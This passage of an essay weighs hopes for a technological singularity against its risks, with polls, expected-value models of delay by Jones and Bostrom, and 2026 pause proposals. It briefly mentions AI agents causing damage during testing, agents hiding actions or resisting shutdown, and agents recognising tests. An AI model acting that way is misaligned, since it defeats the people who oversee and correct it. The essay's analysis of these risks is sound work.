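Hope for the singularity does resemble religious hope, but the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for musical harmonies in the planets' orbits because he thought God had put them there, and his search led him to a correct law of planetary motion. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion is no weaker when the person repeating it is afraid of dying. Predictions of doom also resemble religious prophecy, so anyone who dismisses the hope for that reason would have to dismiss much of the fear as well.

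The origin of a belief can still affect how much weight other people should give it. If someone would believe in the singularity whether or not the evidence supported it, their confidence is not evidence that it will happen. Kurzweil at least gave dates, so events can prove him wrong. A believer who moved the dates whenever one passed would deserve Lanier's description.

In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) objects on secular grounds, accusing believers of wishful thinking and careless extrapolation, and of distracting the public from problems that technology is already causing. One of his examples is the rate of communication between brains and computers, which rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts extended the trend to predict that it would match speech by 2020. Nordmann thought this fanciful because sending each bit took so much concentration.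 In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that an implant had let a paralysed woman communicate at 62 words a minute by trying to speak. The enthusiasts' reasoning may have been careless, but this result, though late and less than half the speed of ordinary conversation, was much closer to their forecast than to five letters a minute.

The criticism that talk of the singularity distracts from present problems has also weakened since 2008, because AI's present problems and its possible future ones now overlap. Interpreting the singularity as a religious idea is more useful for explaining why people find it attractive, and why some of them think so little about who would own it or who would govern.

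### What the public wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. More than 71,000 people have signed it. They include five Nobel laureates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Someone who hopes for a singularity could also sign, because the Statement would allow superintelligence to be developed once those conditions were met.

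The institute released a poll at the same time. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and that it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Sixty-four per cent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, made up of 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34 per cent who would accept it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable.

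The survey also asked whether particular benefits and risks were good reasons to develop superhuman AI or to leave it alone.

| Good reason to develop it | % | Good reason not to | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67 | Potential extinction of humanity | 66 |
| Creating abundance | 66 | Replacing human decision-making | 65 |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58 | Concentration of power | 65 |
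| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53 | Transformation of human society and values | 61 |

Respondents took the loss of self-government almost as seriously as extinction. They also seemed less keen on ending death than on curing diseases, which 83 per cent called a good reason to develop expert-level AI. But the question about diseases concerned a less powerful kind of AI, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to their views on mortality.

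Polls from the autumn of 2026 mostly asked about AI in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults in which most wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent said development was too fast and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society, although 50 per cent thought it was good for them personally. It also found that 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54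 per cent saw a high risk of greater economic inequality.

These results are good evidence that most Americans distrust the present course of AI development, but poor evidence about whether a successful singularity would be desirable, because the questions do not separate the appeal of superintelligence from the risk of developing it. The 34 per cent who want proof of safety may have no objection to superintelligence itself. Some of the 30 per cent who answered "never" may dislike the idea of a world with superintelligence, while others may doubt that anyone could make it safe. A survey of desirability would have to ask people to assume that superintelligence was safe and that everyone shared the benefits, and their answers would still be guesses because nobody has lived in such a world.

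Public opinion matters more to who may decide on a singularity than to whether one would be desirable. A surgeon shouldn't operate on a patient who has refused, even if the operation would help, and a company that imposed a singularity on an unwilling public would be doing something similar to everyone. So even people who expect to like the result have a reason to require public consent. American consent wouldn't be enough, since about 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States.

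## How to weigh the arguments together

A person can find several objections to the singularity convincing and still have reason to hope for it, because the objections concern how likely different outcomes are and how good they would be. The hope is reasonable only if the good outcomes are likely enough and good enough to make the singularity better than the alternatives.

### What an assessment needs

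An assessment has to begin with a particular version of the singularity and a date, because evidence against infinite growth by 2030 is poor evidence against a tenfold acceleration by 2050. For the second version, an assessor might give a 95 per cent chance that no disaster interrupts progress first, a 30 per cent chance of the acceleration if none does, and a 15 per cent chance that the acceleration, if it comes, causes an existential catastrophe. The chance of a singularity that goes well is then 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.85, or about 24 per cent. The chance of one that causes an existential catastrophe is about 4 per cent, and the chance of no singularity is about 72 per cent.

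To make a decision, we also need to know how much each outcome is worth and what the alternatives are. The table below uses invented numbers, with an existential catastrophe worth 0 and a successful singularity worth 100. An enthusiast thinks ordinary progress would be worth much less than a successful singularity, while a sceptic thinks it would be worth nearly as much.

| Option | Chance of existential catastrophe (%) | Value otherwise: enthusiast / sceptic | Expected value: enthusiast / sceptic |
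|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity as soon as possible | 15 | 100 / 100 | 85 / 85 |
| Deliberate delay, then a singularity | 8 | 98 / 98 | 90 / 90 |
| Slower progress without a singularity | 5 | 80 / 96 | 76 / 91 |
| AI for narrow uses only | 3 | 70 / 95 | 68 / 92 |
| Permanent renunciation of advanced AI | 3 | 40 / 90 | 39 / 87 |

The enthusiast and the sceptic agree about every risk but rank the options differently. An immediate singularity is the enthusiast's second choice and the sceptic's last. Both prefer a delay to an immediate singularity, but only because the delay cuts the risk from 15 to 8 per cent. If the risk stayed at 15 per cent, the delay would score 83 and be worse than an immediate singularity.

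AI can be dangerous even when limited to narrow uses. Nielsen describes Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its makers left viruses that infect people out of the training data, so the model is very bad at producing them. Nielsen thinks further training could easily undo this precaution, and researchers developing gene therapies have a commercial reason to do so.

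A large enough possible gain can also dominate an assessment, even when it is very unlikely. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for a wallet and promises to return with a million dollars. If the wallet holds $10 and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he keeps his word, handing it over has an expected value of $100. Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ possible lives lost for each century of delay can likewise make almost any gamble on the far future look worthwhile. An assessor can avoid this by capping the value assigned to any outcome or by ignoring very small probabilities.

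### How the objections affect one another

Some objections weaken others. Someone who is sure that runaway growth can't happen should worry less about a machine that outgrows human control. Naudé, for example, dismissed both ideas in 2022 as "still science fiction". If the assessor with the 2050 forecast halves the estimated chance of runaway growth, the chance of catastrophe falls from about 4 to 2 per cent, but the chance of success also falls, from 24 to 12. Doubts about growth therefore make the gamble less important but don't worsen its odds. Some dangers would remain even without runaway growth. A terrorist could misuse AI that never surpasses human ability, and a government could bomb a rival's data centres because it wrongly expected a superintelligence.

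Delay raises the risk of an external catastrophe, but it also gives safety researchers more time to reduce the risk of the transition itself. With an external hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, waiting thirty years instead of five raises the chance of an external catastrophe from 1 to 6 per cent. If the extra time cut transition risk from 20 to 5 per cent, the chance of avoiding both dangers would still rise from 79 to 89 per cent. A critic who stresses the external hazards of a long delay should therefore not also assume the high transition risk of a rushed project.

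Multiplying separate estimates for each step can also understate the risk when the steps share causes. The economist Charles Jones points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that the worlds in which AI brings the greatest gains also seem the likeliest to bring existential risk. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, a singularity has a 60 per cent chance of happening and, if it does, a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. In the other, the figures are 10 and 5 per cent. Multiplying the averages, 35 and 17.5 per cent, gives a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe, but calculating the chance in each world and then averaging gives 9 per cent. Assessors can avoid this error by estimating each step as if the earlier ones had happened, as Carlsmith did. The chances of an AI race and a war over Taiwan also depend on each other, because the race could cause the war and the war could interrupt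 the race.

### Whether a delay would help

Let r be the transition risk if people build superhuman AI now, s the risk if they wait D years, and h the yearly chance of an external catastrophe. Waiting improves humanity's chance of survival if

(1 − s) exp(−hD) > 1 − r

If r is 10 per cent, h is 0.2 per cent and the delay lasts 20 years, s has to fall below about 6.3 per cent. The table gives the threshold for other delays and hazards, again with r at 10 per cent.

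| Delay | h = 0.02% a year | h = 0.2% a year | h = 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9.9% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| 20 years | 9.6% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| 50 years | 9.1% | 0.5% | impossible |

The first column is probably the most realistic, because h should include only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers, and most interruptions would be temporary. In that case, even a small improvement in safety would justify a long wait for someone who cares only about humanity's survival.

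A delay can also be too long. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that the best time to deploy AGI is when safety is improving only as fast as the background danger accumulates. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so spreading safety techniques could encourage them to deploy sooner.

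The inequality leaves out people who would die during the delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, which adds up to about 1.2 billion over 20 years. If a 20-year delay cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points, it would save about 400 million of the people now alive, on average. But if superintelligence could prevent more than about a third of those 1.2 billion deaths, the delay would lose more of these lives than it saved. It would also postpone cures for diseases that disable people without killing them.

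The inequality also assumes that the delay works, but a delay that would help if everyone kept to it can do harm when cheating is likely. Suppose 20 years of careful work would cut the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, and h is 0.2 per cent. If everyone keeps to the delay, the chance of survival rises from 90 to 91 per cent. But if there is an even chance that the agreement collapses at once and a less careful rival goes ahead with a 15 per cent risk, the overall chance of survival falls to 88 per cent.

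### How much risk faster growth could justify

Jones asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. His answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and let death be worth 0. Two formulas that fit his estimate are

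u = 6 + ln c and u = 7 − 1/c

Both formulas value present life at 6. Doubling consumption raises this to 6.7 in the first and 6.5 in the second. Infinite consumption has infinite value in the first but a value of only 7 in the second, one-sixth more than the present. Someone who accepts the second formula should therefore risk no more than a 1 in 7 chance of extinction for infinite wealth, even if living standards would otherwise never rise again. Jones assumes they would rise by 2 per cent a year without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent.

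His full results depend on γ, which is higher the faster extra consumption loses value. γ is 1 in the first formula and 2 in the second. The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction, in per cent, that a society should accept. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10%, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
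|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 93.4 | 57.2 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 26.5 | 26.9 |

When γ is 2 or 3, moving from fast growth to infinite wealth adds little to people's welfare, but longer life adds a great deal. Someone who hopes for the singularity because it would make people rich should therefore accept much less risk than someone who hopes it will keep people alive. Jones finds the results for a γ of 1 or less unappealing, because they justify taking any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

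The results for longer lives depend on whose welfare is counted. Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date and keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate means more people. If families had fewer children and the population grew no faster than before, the benefit would disappear from his total, although the people who lived longer would still be glad of it. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table gives.

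Jones's second model offers a choice between using AI now and never using it. He notes that it may be better to wait until further research can no longer reduce the risk. Thomas Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow pauses, and his corrected calculations show that pausing is best in some cases.

### Bostrom's case for going soon

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people who are already alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if

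(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk of extinction below about 97 per cent is worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People could also wait for AI to become safer. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is

t = (1/k) ln [p (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk now, k is the rate at which it falls, m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after success (1/1,400). A negative answer means launching at once. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, k is about 0.105. The best delay is then eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years when it starts at 50.

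These short delays result mainly from counting deaths from ageing, so two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree by years about when to build it. When those deaths are counted, with a starting risk of 10 per cent and the same progress in safety, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch immediately. Someone who cares only whether humanity survives would ignore ordinary deaths and count only the external hazard. If that hazard is 0.2 per cent a year, the best delay is about 16 years, by which time the transition risk has fallen to 1.9 per cent.

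Other assumptions matter less. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay for a starting risk of 20 per cent grows from eight months to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. It falls to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good, then rises to 1.1 years if people are also somewhat reluctant to gamble with the years they already have.

In his more realistic models, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study a finished system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for almost four months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and still leaves about a 10 per cent chance that the technology kills everyone. Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the technology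 quickly, then pause briefly before using it widely.

The advice assumes that the danger begins at launch. The break-in at Hugging Face gives reason to doubt this, since those agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them. The model also assumes that the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence succeeds, although new treatments would take time to develop and distribute. The model could support a long delay if narrow AI or ordinary medicine slowed ageing first. Bostrom calculates that if people expected ageing to slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years would harm them less than waiting ten years does now, but he doesn't say how likely this is.

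Many critics object to considering only people alive today. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant said that this view "obviously shouldn't be the basis of societal decision-making". Another replied that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about people abroad, let alone people in future millennia. That is true, but it doesn't justify their view. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

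### Positions taken in 2026

The most prominent proposal of the summer was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that AI company employees published on 28 July. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories want what a passage quoted by Reece (2026) calls "the option to buy time". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

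The signatories want governments involved because a company that slows down alone loses its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer a slower race, but each gains by continuing if the other slows down.

Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. This is the easiest step because no rival has to agree to it. But evaluators can only provide information, which a company under pressure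 may not act on. Politics may also be too slow for the other two steps. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

Governments have shown that they can delay a model's release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that American officials' concerns had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Slowing the research behind such models would be harder, because a company can continue it in private.

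Yudkowsky and Soares want a much stricter policy: a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that they nevertheless seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

The case for speed rests on the lives that superintelligence might save and on the ways a pause could go wrong, many of which Bostrom lists. An early pause might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would do more good. Research might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might leap ahead when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, especially if one worldwide authority enforced it. Bostrom thinks the least risky pause is one where the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends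 when a competitor catches up. He admits the leader may be only a few months ahead.

The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this position in *Full speed ahead*, where he calls the accelerationism he sees in recent papers by Bostrom and Amodei "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Yet Bostrom and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" partly agree. Bostrom's advice to pause near the end is useless unless someone can enforce the pause, and the signatories ask governments to develop the means to do that. People who favour speed now therefore have good reason to support the letter, although they may disagree with its signatories about when to use those means.

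### What evidence should change an assessment

Some observations are much more informative than others. A decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1 per cent should, after ten years without one, raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50 to 52 per cent. Researchers can learn about AI's behaviour much faster because they can test an agent thousands of times, although the results are less useful if the agent recognises the tests. The table lists observations that should change an assessor's estimates.

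| Estimate | Reasons to raise it | Reasons to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of runaway growth | Research speeds up even when the number of researchers and chips stays the same | AI does more of the research, but progress is no faster |
| Chance of an interruption | Nuclear powers fight each other directly, or fighting begins around Taiwan | More countries make advanced chips, and new vaccines reach people within weeks |
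| Transition risk | More capable agents hide their actions or resist shutdown more often | Several generations of agents obey their limits in realistic tests that outsiders run |
| Value of success | AI produces treatments that slow ageing, and most people share the gains | A few owners keep the gains, or people can't take back decisions they have given to AI |
| Value of delay | Inspectors can detect secret training runs, and risks fall during a pause | Rivals cheat, or safety research stalls |
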